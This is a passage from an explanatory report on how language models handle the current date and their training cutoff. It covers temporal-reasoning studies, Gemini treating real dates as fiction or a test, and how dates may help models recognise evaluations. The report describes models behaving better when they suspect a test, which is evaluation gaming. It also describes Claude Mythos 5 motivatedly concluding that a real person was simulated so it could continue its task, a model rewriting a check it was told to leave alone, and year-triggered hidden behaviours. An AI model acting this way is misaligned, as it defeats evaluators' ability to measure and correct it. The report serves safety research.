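- 689 questions about the consequences of later events (19.2%)

In one question of the last kind, a model with a 2018 cutoff had to give the year of the Tokyo Olympics. The right answer from that standpoint is 2020, the scheduled year, because nobody knew in 2018 that the pandemic would delay the Games to 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to detect without a hint that answering 2021 would rely on information from after the cutoff.

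Models trained to reason before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3.

Asai and colleagues reused the three sets of questions and one of the two prompts. By the same measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 56.7% of the questions about consequences, against 14.4% in the original study. Asai and colleagues had left out questions that any of their models got wrong without the prompt, and may also have presented the rest differently. Either way, such percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions and shouldn't be read as a fixed property of the model.

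The researchers also tested question-recall, in which the model writes a sentence listing relevant facts with their years. Combining it with self-recall, in which the model first restates its cutoff, raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of correct answers about consequences from 39.0% to 58.6%. GPT-4o reached 66.4% with both, slightly more than with self-recall alone.

They also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The model knew the year of every event, so the right answer was always no. The basic prompt succeeded 72.0% of the time on average, and the two sentences raised this to 89.5%. The basic prompt did worst, at 67.3%, when the cutoff was the year of the event.

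Models can use the true date more easily than they can ignore later facts, so the failures of false dates don't show that true ones fail too. But the experiments show that a date in an instruction affects answers to questions obviously about time much more than answers to questions where time matters only indirectly. Qian and colleagues found a similar limit, in that models given a past date stopped claiming to know outcomes but kept answering just as accurately. Having a model restate today's date and its cutoff before it answers might help as self-recall does, but Asai and colleagues tested only past cutoffs.

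### Outdated medical advice

Doctors' organisations revise their treatment guidelines every few years, and a model may have learned several versions. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about real revisions, using language models to find what had changed and draft the questions. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other treatments and "I don't know".

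| Model | Current | Outdated | Other treatments | Don't know | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

When GPT-5 picked a wrong treatment, it picked the outdated one about five times out of six, even though the questions named the year of the guideline. Adding today's date to the system prompt would therefore be unlikely to help much.

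Stating the cutoff wouldn't solve the problem either, because accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A model that warned users only about developments after its cutoff would not flag many of its outdated answers. Guan and colleagues, too, suspect a shortage of recent text.

The models were also poor at matching a recommendation to its period. For guidelines with exactly two versions, the researchers asked about both recommendations as of every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old one to the new one at the right year in only 3.6% of cases. The test is strict, because a few stray answers are enough to cause a failure.

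### Searching with the right date

Search can supply the missing facts, but the model has to find the right page and prefer it to older ones. In the medical test, one set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3%, and another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure Guan and colleagues examined, the model found the correct guideline but also collected web pages that may have contradicted it.

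*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested search with 320 Chinese questions whose answers change often. One asks whether the National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances tomorrow. A program fetches the correct answer from the official website at test time. As Phan and Nguyen note, the models had the current time in their system prompts, but even the best answered only about 46% of the questions correctly.

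Poor searching caused 45% of the errors, often because a model relied on search result snippets and never opened the page. Models also lost track of the date. They would find a page about an event in 2024 and then treat 2024 as the present for the rest of the task. Even when a prompt begins with the correct date, other dates in the search results can still mislead the model.

Ordinary users still get outdated answers. Soon after Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (2026) put five questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup, but Claude named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest phones, although it could search the web. According to the reporter, a model has to detect that it needs to search. New iPhones come out every September, so the current date and the training cutoff give a model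 good reason to search.

### Tasks that have nothing to do with dates

Most requests, such as a translation or an algebra problem, don't depend on the date, but a date in the system prompt can still change the answers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on standard tests with every date in 2024, changing nothing else. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 on math problems, where the largest gap was 14.4.

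The best and worst of several hundred runs will always be some way apart, so these gaps are less alarming than they sound. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B's score typically varied between dates by 0.78% of its average. Rewording the system prompt caused the same amount of variation.

No date was consistently better. A date that raised one model's score was about as likely to lower another's, so a developer can't rely on a particular date to improve a model. The researchers didn't test a prompt without a date, so it's unknown whether adding one lowers accuracy. The variation matters most when two models have similar scores. On MMLU, changing the date from 26 to 27 June 2024 swapped the ranking of the top two models.

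## When a model takes the real date for fiction or a test

A correct date doesn't help if the model treats it as false. Since 2025, users of Google's Gemini models have reported that the models take the real date for a typo, a trick or part of an invented scenario.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, he told the model that it was 17 November 2025, and it answered that he was trying to trick it. According to Karpathy's own post, which Mowshowitz (2025) quotes in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence with No Spine*, he then gave the model news articles and images, which it called AI-generated fakes. It also argued that real Wikipedia entries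 were fakes, and listed "dead giveaways" in the thumbnails from a Google image search.

Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong". It confirmed the headlines he had shown it and apologised for "gaslighting" him.

The model had no internal clock, and its training data contained almost nothing from 2025. The news it called wild included the Philadelphia Eagles' Super Bowl win in February of that year. Karpathy also suspected he had an earlier version of the model with a "stale system prompt", so an outdated line in the prompt may have made things worse.

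### Earlier reports about Gemini 2.5

Gemini 2.5 had done much the same in April 2025. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user was working on a script when the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and blamed the user's system clock. The user replied that it was 3 April 2025. The reasoning then listed four explanations:

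- a typo, which it rated most likely
- a user who sincerely believed it was 2025
- a user testing its awareness of the date
- a computer with its clock set wrong

The list left out the true explanation, that the model's own year was out of date. The model answered that it was 3 April 2024 according to its "internal system clock". It had taken the day and month from the conversation and the year from its training.

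Others in the thread had similar trouble. One user, who was using Gemini to fix a fault in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing company accounts, wrote that the model kept blaming the fault on the computers having the wrong date, which sent the user looking for a problem that didn't exist. Another, who had shared a security camera picture, played along and convinced the model that he was sending it information from the future. In a different thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Feedback*, the model also took its user for a time traveller. Long conversations like these may have turned into role-play, so they are weaker evidence than the first exchange.

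One participant reported that the Gemini website gave the right date while AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did not. Another replied that models in AI Studio have no tools unless the user turns them on. The lack of tools explains why the model didn't have the date, but not why it rejected the date when a user supplied it.

### When the date itself looks like part of a test

Gemini 3 sometimes doubted the date even when the system prompt stated it. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked the model to edit her work. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from her account, the model's reasoning treats the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because of that date and partly because of its mention of GPT-5, which the model took for an invented product. The model then returned ordinary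 editing suggestions, with no hint that it had read her reporting as fiction.

Three months later, in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro four questions and read the reasoning behind its answers.

| Question | How the reasoning accounted for news from 2025 and 2026 | Did it mention testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | alternate reality or satire | no |
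| Which language models are at the frontier? | speculation about future products | no |
| What about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show*? | simulated search results | yes |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | a forecasting exercise, a fictional setting or a wrong clock | yes |

On the third question, the model wrote in its reasoning that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it was probably being tested on whether it could treat an invented future as real. The prompt included the current date, 12 February 2026, to tell the model when it was, but the model cited that date as further evidence that the conversation was staged.

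It is unclear from either account how often this happens. jefftk chose four examples that showed the problem and said only that he still saw it often. Mowshowitz quotes another user, who reported that Gemini doubted the date in a "substantial fraction" of his sessions in the coding tool Cursor, even after searching the web.

The reasoning that users see may also differ from what the model wrote. Blair described hers as lightly summarised. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, suspect that a second, smaller model rewrites Gemini's reasoning in its own voice. A summary could exaggerate a passing doubt. But they also watched the models in AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI systems work together for weeks with little human help. They report confusion in Gemini 3 Pro's posts to the other models there, and say that it believed it was operating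 in a "simulated 2025".

### From a later date to a staged scenario

A model that has learned to treat 2024 as the present and then reads an article dated November 2025 can explain the mismatch in three ways: its own year is out of date, the article is wrong or forged, or somebody staged the situation. Its choice depends on how confident it was in the year and how often it expects to encounter false documents.

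Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the year is 2025 rather than 2024. Suppose also that such an article is 20 times as likely to appear in 2025, when it would be ordinary news, as in 2024, when somebody would have had to mistype, forge or invent it. The article raises the odds to 20 to 99, or about 1 to 5. This is a large move towards the truth, but the model still rates the article as probably false.

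A second article would multiply the odds by 20 again, to about 4 to 1 in favor of 2025, but only if it were independent of the first. Anyone willing to forge one article would forge another, so more documents from a suspected forger add little evidence. This would explain why Karpathy's additional evidence didn't persuade the model. A web search is different because the user doesn't control the results. The model accepted the date after a search in Karpathy's case, but not in jefftk's, where its reasoning also treated the search results as suspect.

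Models don't necessarily do this arithmetic, but it shows that the mistake is in the starting odds of 1 to 99. Gemini 3 Pro's stated cutoff is January 2025, so nobody could have been using the finished model in 2024. With starting odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the later year, the same article would only have confirmed what the model already assumed.

### Why Gemini might prefer the stranger explanation

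The simplest explanation is that Gemini is too confident in an early estimate of the current year. Models commonly give a training cutoff that is too early. In the comparison by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its cutoff as September 2022, 19 months before the date Anthropic gives, and Amazon's Nova Lite, released in March 2025, gave October 2021. Karpathy's example also fits this explanation, since the model changed its answer once the search tool gave it enough evidence.

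But if the error is this common, it can't easily explain why most stories of elaborate disbelief are about Gemini. Those stories come from user reports, not a survey, and other companies' apps may do more to explain the date. Anthropic, for instance, tells Claude in its prompts to expect a gap between its cutoff and the present.

Training against manipulation could also contribute. Developers train models to resist people who use false claims to get around the rules, and to distrust instructions hidden in web pages. A user who insists on an improbable date and keeps producing documents to prove it looks a little like an attacker. This would explain the accusations against Karpathy, but it fits the other cases poorly. jefftk asked everyday questions and wasn't trying to persuade the model of anything, and Gemini 2.5 treated a typo as more likely than a test.

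Blair's theory is that Google trained Gemini 3 on too many evaluations. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Many of these tasks use made-up documents and simulated tools, so a model could learn to expect them everywhere. Blair speculates that this habit raised Gemini's test scores, so Google had no reason to remove it.

The best evidence for her theory comes from cases with no surprising date. When Blair gave Gemini 3 a casual coding task that needed no search and asked how likely it was to be in an evaluation, it gave figures between 10% and 65%. The question itself introduces the idea of an evaluation, so these figures mean little on their own. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test without being asked about evaluations. When asked to verify the numbers from a lottery draw more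 than twenty years ago, it wrote that they were probably a "fabricated test of hallucination or accuracy". It was in fact being tested, but confusion about the current date can't explain its suspicion, because the draw was so long ago.

The three explanations are compatible. A model that places itself in too early a year starts out giving the real date lower odds, and training on attacks or artificial tasks makes fake documents seem more common to it. Even a model that was sure the year was 2024 would accept a later date after reading one article if it considered forgeries almost impossible. User reports can't separate the causes. Google's training data might, but they are not public.

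### What happens to the answer

The doubts often don't show in the answer the user reads. jefftk found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, and it correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the Department of War after dismissing the news about him as satire. But it wasted time and tokens reasoning about the real world as if it were hypothetical.

Other users got worse results. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* (2025), the model reviewed a long document and correctly gave the date as 3 April 2025. It then described events from January to March 2025 as future events and recommended rewriting them as "possibilities, projections" or plans. Following this advice would have made true statements false. The model also objected to a footnote recording a visit to a web page on 1 April, two days earlier.

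In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user was converting a website with Antigravity, Google's coding tool, when the model offered to add references about a war. Every link the user checked was dead, and the model's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. The Gemini app gave the same user several good, current links. The user guessed that Google had tuned the coding model differently, but the app may have searched the web while the coding tool did not.

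Fact-checking software can make related mistakes. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a model that judged videos by their content and treated 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date, although 2024 was a leap year. The error helped it label a genuine video as fake. A second model in the same system, which looked for outside evidence, treated a lack of evidence as proof that an event hadn't happened. The leap-day error is unrelated to a training cutoff, but both models rejected something true because it didn't match what they had learned or found.

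### Other developers' models in 2026

Gemini isn't the only model that has dismissed real news. ChatGPT flatly denied Nicolás Maduro's capture in January 2026, but the published answer disputed only that event, not the year.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 provides a closer parallel. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model had treated a real person as a simulated character. When they asked the model whether the person was real, about 12% of its answers cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial. Anthropic released the model in June 2026, so the model should have expected those dates. In about 1% of answers, it treated independent websites' agreement on the date as suspicious, though such agreement is better evidence that the date was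 right.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning. All the invalid arguments they recorded supported the conclusion that the model was in a simulation, which would have allowed it to carry on with its task. The unfamiliar year may therefore have been more a convenient argument for Mythos 5 than the source of its doubt. This explanation fits Gemini less well, because Gemini gained nothing by deciding that a newsletter was fiction.

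### Whether supplying the date is enough

Stating the date did not prevent Gemini's errors about time in the cases where users could see the reasoning. Blair's and jefftk's prompts both contained the right date, but the model treated it as part of the fiction. In the document review, Gemini 2.5 accepted the date but still treated the previous three months as the future. Similarly, in the OLMo2 experiments, a line in the prompt changed the year a model stated but seldom changed its use of tense.

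A model may also accept the date in one kind of question and reject it in another. In January 2026, Gemini 3 correctly told Futurism what next year was, while Google's AI Overview at one point gave the current year as 2025. A month later, Gemini 3.0 Pro was dismissing news from 2026 as satire. A model can work out next year from the year in its prompt, but to accept the news it has to accept a year of events it has never read about.

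Search results help more because they supply some of those events, although the model can doubt them too. A prompt could also state the cutoff and explain that people use a model long after its training ends, which is the explanation missing from Gemini 2.5's list. The user reports don't compare the same questions with and without such a line, and they don't cover Google's newest models, so they can't show how well it would work or whether it is still necessary.

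## How a date can help a model tell a test from real use

Gemini mistook ordinary requests for tests. Safety evaluators worry more about a model that recognises a real test and behaves better because of it.

Test results can then understate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real use. Evaluators would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%), but the rate among users would be 10% if the model never mistook real use for a test.

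A date is one of many clues a model could use to recognise a test. How useful it is depends on how often similar dates appear in real use.

### How recognising a test changes behaviour

Even a short hint can change how a model responds. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four models on the same prompts in six languages, with one of five notes placed before each prompt. Compared with a note describing ordinary deployment, a note announcing a scored safety evaluation changed the models' behaviour by an average of 13.8 points on harmful prompts and 3.9 on harmless ones. Two less explicit notes about evaluation changed it by 9.0 and 7.1 points on harmful prompts. A note about logging responses to improve the product changed it by only 2.5.

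*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes how other researchers edited a model's reasoning directly. The model's covert behaviour increased when they removed passages in which it considered whether it was being evaluated, and decreased when they inserted such passages from another transcript. The edits did not explain all of the behaviour, possibly because the model still suspects a test after the visible passages are deleted.

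Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports that some models comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real-world consequences.

Not every experiment found a large effect. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) made their coding tests more realistic and found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated, for example by rewriting a check the user had asked it to leave alone. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation had at most small effects on open models' answers.

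The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so evaluators are unsure how far to trust a good result. According to the LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing group Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

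### When a date is evidence of a test

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a conversation is a test, once the model has seen a particular kind of date in it:

P(test | date) = P(date | test) × P(test) ÷ [P(date | test) × P(test) + P(date | real use) × P(real use)]

P(date | test) is the share of tests that contain such a date, and P(date | real use) is the share of real conversations that do. P(test) is the share of all conversations that are tests.

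Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of a model's conversations are tests. A date more than a year old appears as the current date in 40% of the tests and 2% of the real conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations:

| | Tests | Real conversations | Probability of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| With an old date | 200 | 190 | 51% |
| Without an old date | 300 | 9,310 | 3% |

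An old date raises the probability of a test from 5% to 51% because old dates are 20 times as common in tests as in real use. If they appeared in 2% of tests, the same as in real use, 10 tests and 190 real conversations would contain one, and the probability would stay at 5%. It would also stay at 5% if old dates appeared in 40% of both. A date is evidence of a test only if its frequency differs between tests and real use.

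*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tasks. If tests and real use contain the same mix of tasks, suspicious tasks will make a model suspect a test about equally often in both, so the test results will still represent real use. In the first example, a model that wrongly suspected a test in 80% of real conversations would misbehave with users 2.8% of the time, the same rate the evaluators measured.

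How much an old date matters also depends on the other clues. Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and the models often described the situations as unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Suppose the clues in such a scenario already put a model's estimated probability of a test at 90%. An old date that is 20 times as common in tests as in real use would raise it to over 99%, but correcting the date would only bring it back to 90%. In an ordinary coding task with few other clues, the same correction would lower the probability from 51% to 5%.

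A model can't look up these frequencies, so it has to learn from training what tests tend to look like. It may learn this incorrectly, as Gemini apparently did.

### What the model needs to know for each clue

Dates can help a model recognize a test in several ways, some of which don't require it to know its cutoff or the current date.

| Clue | Points to | Needs the cutoff? | Needs the current date? |
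|---|---|---|---|
| Old date in a reused test | a test | Yes, if the old date is before the cutoff | Yes, if the old date is after the cutoff |
| Dates in the scenario that contradict each other | a test | No | No |
| A clock that runs unnaturally | a test | No | No |
| No date where the product always gives one | a test | No | No |
| Unfamiliar but plausible events after the cutoff | real use | Yes | No, but it helps |

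A reused test may still contain the date it was written. If a prompt tells GPT-5.4 that today is 3 March 2025, its cutoff of 31 August 2025 shows that the date is false, because nobody could have used the model before its training data existed. If the model were given the mistaken cutoff of June 2024 that a user found in its hidden prompt instead, the same date would look normal.

If the test gives the date as 10 March 2026 and a developer runs it again in September, the cutoff doesn't help the model notice that the date is wrong. The model needs the real date from another source, such as a search tool or a line that the provider adds. GPT-5 mini had such a line in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, but its notes on the conflict with the programmer's date didn't mention a test, so a model may notice a wrong date without recognising a test.

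Real users also cause conflicts between dates, for instance by returning to an old conversation or living in a different time zone from the server. A one-day conflict is therefore weak evidence of a test, but a two-year conflict is probably better evidence because fewer ordinary situations would produce it.

A model can notice a contradiction inside the scenario without any outside knowledge. For example, the prompt might give the date as 3 March while a log file contains entries from 5 March. Tests in which another AI model plays the user and makes up the files, as in Anthropic's testing tool Petri, may be especially prone to such contradictions. Petri calls this other model the auditor. It has no clock either, so unless somebody gives it the date, it has to guess one for every email and file it invents.

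*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. An older auditor might set its scenarios in a year that the newer model knows has passed. The paper did not examine the dates in its simulations, so this is only a plausible source of error.

A clock can also look wrong because of how it moves. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, describes an agent that treated its environment as simulated mostly because the clock moved forward with each tool call. On a real computer, time passes whether or not the agent does anything. The agent still didn't conclude that anyone had made up the people or data for its benefit, so a model can recognise an artificial environment without treating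 the whole situation as a test.

A missing date is a clue only if the model knows what its normal input looks like. Suppose a chat app includes the date in 99% of real conversations, but its developer includes it in only half of the tests. If 500 of 10,000 conversations are tests, 250 tests and 95 real conversations would have no date. A missing date would then raise the probability of a test from 5% to 72%.

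But customers who use the same model through the API may leave out the date. If 30% of all real conversations had no date, the same calculation would give 8%. A missing date would then mean little unless the model had some other way to distinguish API requests from conversations in the app.

### Events the model has never heard of

Unfamiliar events can be evidence of real use. Someone writing a test before the model's cutoff can't include later events except by making them up. A user may ask about yesterday's election and share several articles that agree on the details. A model that knows its cutoff can recognise that the election is too recent to be in its training data, and it can use the current date to judge how much else it may have missed.

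An appendix to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an early experiment with this kind of reasoning. A model gave September 2021 as the end of its pre-training data and concluded that the data could not include later news articles. The researchers caution that the model may have gotten the cutoff from a hidden prompt or from fine-tuning.

A model can recognise that an article is newer than its training data more easily than it can recognise real use. Tests and real conversations both take place after pre-training, and a tester can copy yesterday's news into a prompt as easily as a user can. A prompt that mentions recent events therefore can't be an old, unchanged test, but it could still be a new one.

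Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took matching dates as evidence of a simulation. In one answer quoted by Järviniemi and colleagues, it said that the mid-2026 dates on GitHub and other sources were a sign of a "high-fidelity emulated/proxied external world". This was a mistake. By Bayes' rule, matching dates make a simulation more likely only if they are more common in simulations than in reality. Real websites almost always agree on the year, and sites in a perfect simulation would agree just as often, while those in a poor one would agree less often.

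A correct date that a developer adds to every conversation isn't evidence of a test by itself, because it appears equally often in tests and real use. But it can make other clues easier to use. Without a date, a model might assume that an email from 2024 is recent. If the model is told that the year is 2026, it can tell that the email is two years old. That would be evidence of a test if old emails were more common in tests than in real use.

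### How well models recognise tests

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024, and some of its tasks measure whether a model can tell test inputs from inputs in real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models, when asked, could tell evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts with accuracy well above chance. Donnelly and colleagues note this finding in their review of the field.

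A date can also affect a model that isn't trying to recognise a test. Van Adrichem and colleagues remark generally that models can have hidden behaviours that depend on the current year, citing *Sleeper Agents* (2024) and a December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues as evidence. A test run in one year might therefore reveal little about the model's behaviour in the next.

How easily models recognise a test depends on the task. Souly and colleagues collected real coding sessions from the UK AI Security Institute, where they work, and had an AI simulate sessions with the same tasks. They then asked three Claude models from 2025 which transcript in each pair came from a test. Two did worse than guessing, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models did much better when the simulated sessions involved opportunities to sabotage safety research.

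Newer models are better at telling a test from real use, at least with standard simulations. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed models one transcript from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

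Many of the tests involved situations that rarely come up in real use, which explains some of this but not all of it. Ahlqvist and colleagues simulated 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages. Even with the best single technique for making the simulations realistic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the simulated session as the real one less than 20% of the time. The tasks were the same, so the models must have used something else, which could have been the user's style, the contents of the files or possibly the dates.

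Comparing two transcripts is also easier than recognising a test from inside one conversation, and Ahlqvist and colleagues regard their measure as closer to an upper limit on models' awareness. Dates could have misled the models in some comparisons. Half of the real transcripts came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations published in 2024, so an old date may have been a sign of real use.

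Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rate conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both mentioned being tested about 1% of the time when answering real users' harmful requests.

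Training can make such suspicions more common even if nobody intends it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a stretch of reinforcement learning for its o3 model that included no alignment tests. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of its abilities.

OpenAI also looked in real use for a broader kind of reasoning it calls metagaming, which means thinking about how somebody might grade or monitor the answer, beyond what the task mentions. It confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be combined using Bayes' rule to estimate how reliable o3's suspicions were.

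### How often models give a date as the reason

Most reasons models give for suspecting a test have nothing to do with dates. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Anthropic's system card for the model covered a test for political flattery that the evaluators called "somewhat clumsy". In Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, the usual reason was the high stakes.

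Kissane and colleagues counted the reasons in one set of coding tests. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 pick out the test from a pair of transcripts, and a second model checked its reasoning for four features:

- a scenario that was too clean
- unrealistic behaviour by the user
- artificial pressure
- inconsistent tool results

None of these four features is specifically about dates, though a wrong timestamp could count as an inconsistent tool result. The researchers chose the features after skimming the reasoning, so they could have missed a reason that rarely came up.

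Roughly 12% of Mythos 5's answers cited dates in 2026 as a reason to think a real person was simulated. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how often dates make models suspicious, but it doesn't show how often that happens in general because it covers only one model, asked directly about one incident.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the dates weren't decisive even there. Järviniemi and colleagues told several models to investigate and report whether the person was real. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the person was simulated, while the others often concluded that the person was real. If the models saw similar dates, the difference must lie mainly in how they interpreted the evidence. However, the researchers had to simulate the investigation too, so they say it is unclear what a reasonable model should have concluded.

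The reasons a model gives are also an incomplete record of what it noticed. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often but mentioned them less. Counting how often it cited a date unprompted would miss any case where it noticed the date but didn't write about it.

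Donnelly and colleagues studied such silent recognition by training the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, and not to discuss the subject in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, which consists of exam-style questions, but in only 2.8% of answers to IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. It also appeared in 14.8% of answers to real WildChat conversations. When the researchers added a line to the system prompt telling the model it was in an evaluation, the WildChat figure rose to 62.1%.

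The system prompt can therefore have a strong effect on whether a model treats a conversation as a test. But a date is a much weaker hint than that line, which announced an evaluation outright. A model can also recognise a test from its format alone, as with the exam-style questions.

The researchers then tried to use the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared to detect whether it had recognised a test. They used ten linear probes, which look for a pattern associated with a concept, and two other kinds of method. None worked reliably. If these methods can't detect that a model has recognised a test, they can't show whether a date was the reason.

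None of these studies isolated the effect of the date. To do that, researchers would have to repeatedly give a model the same tests and real conversations, changing only the date, and compare how often it recognised the tests and how it behaved. The evidence shows that models sometimes cite dates when they suspect a test, but not how often the date causes the suspicion.

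## Telling, withholding or matching dates: the arguments for each policy

Developers have to choose a policy on dates before anyone has measured how much a date helps a model recognise a test. They have five main options.

| Policy | What users get | What a model could still work out | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State both dates in every conversation | Correct ages and deadlines, and warnings about recent events | Whether a date in a test is false or out of date | Keeping both lines correct |
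| State only the current date | Correct ages and deadlines; less reliable warnings | A rough cutoff, usually too early | One line that software can update |
| Provide a clock to consult | The same, but only if the model checks the clock | The exact date, whenever it checks | An extra step for each check |
| Withhold both | Wrong ages and stale news, unless the conversation contains a date | Rough estimates of both dates, and often the exact date from files or web pages | Almost nothing, or a lot if the developer also removes dates from files and search results |
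| State both, and match the dates in tests to those in use | The same as with both dates | Both dates, but with fewer mismatches to notice | Continual work on the tests |

Stating both dates serves users best, provided both are right. The cutoff is more likely to be wrong, because somebody has to change it for each new model. Having both also lets a model check one against the other, which can occasionally cause trouble. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) searched for the dates that most disrupted six open models. Two Llama models lost a lot of accuracy, one of them 36.5 percentage points when its prompt gave a date in the year 3846. They often refused to answer, and some of their refusals mentioned that the date didn't fit the cutoff of December 2023 in the line above. No date from 2024 to 2026 that the researchers scored caused a statistically significant loss,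 so this problem is unlikely to affect ordinary users.

Leaving out the cutoff avoids errors like the one in GPT-5.4's hidden prompt. The omission would have little effect on a model that learned its cutoff in post-training. Other models would tend to assume too early a cutoff and warn users about months their training data covers well.

Giving the model a clock tool keeps the date out of conversations that don't need it, so the prompt for an algebra problem is the same every day. The tool also leaves a record of when the model checked the time. But Phan and Nguyen found that models seldom check unless told to, and a user who asks how old somebody is won't think to tell the model to check the clock.

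If a model is given neither date, it infers the current year from its training, and that year is often a year or more behind. Matching the dates changes nothing for users and leaves the work to the people who build the tests.

### The case for withholding

The argument for withholding both dates has four premises:

1. Dates help a model recognise tests.
2. Recognising a test distorts its results.
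3. Withholding the dates removes the help.
4. Users lose less than safety gains.

Some evidence suggests that dates help models recognize tests. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes cited them, and an old date makes a reused test easy to spot. But a date is a clue only if it is more common in tests than in real use.

There is better evidence that recognizing a test distorts a model's results, though the effect varies in size and some experiments found little of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, states that models can produce different outputs in tests and in deployment if they have situational awareness, the ability to use information about themselves and their circumstances. It adds that research on whether developers can prevent this awareness is still at an early stage.

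The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that withholding the dates removes the help. A model can estimate its cutoff by checking which events it knows about, much as researchers do with news questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that outsiders can also get a good idea of the cutoff from the model's use of tense.

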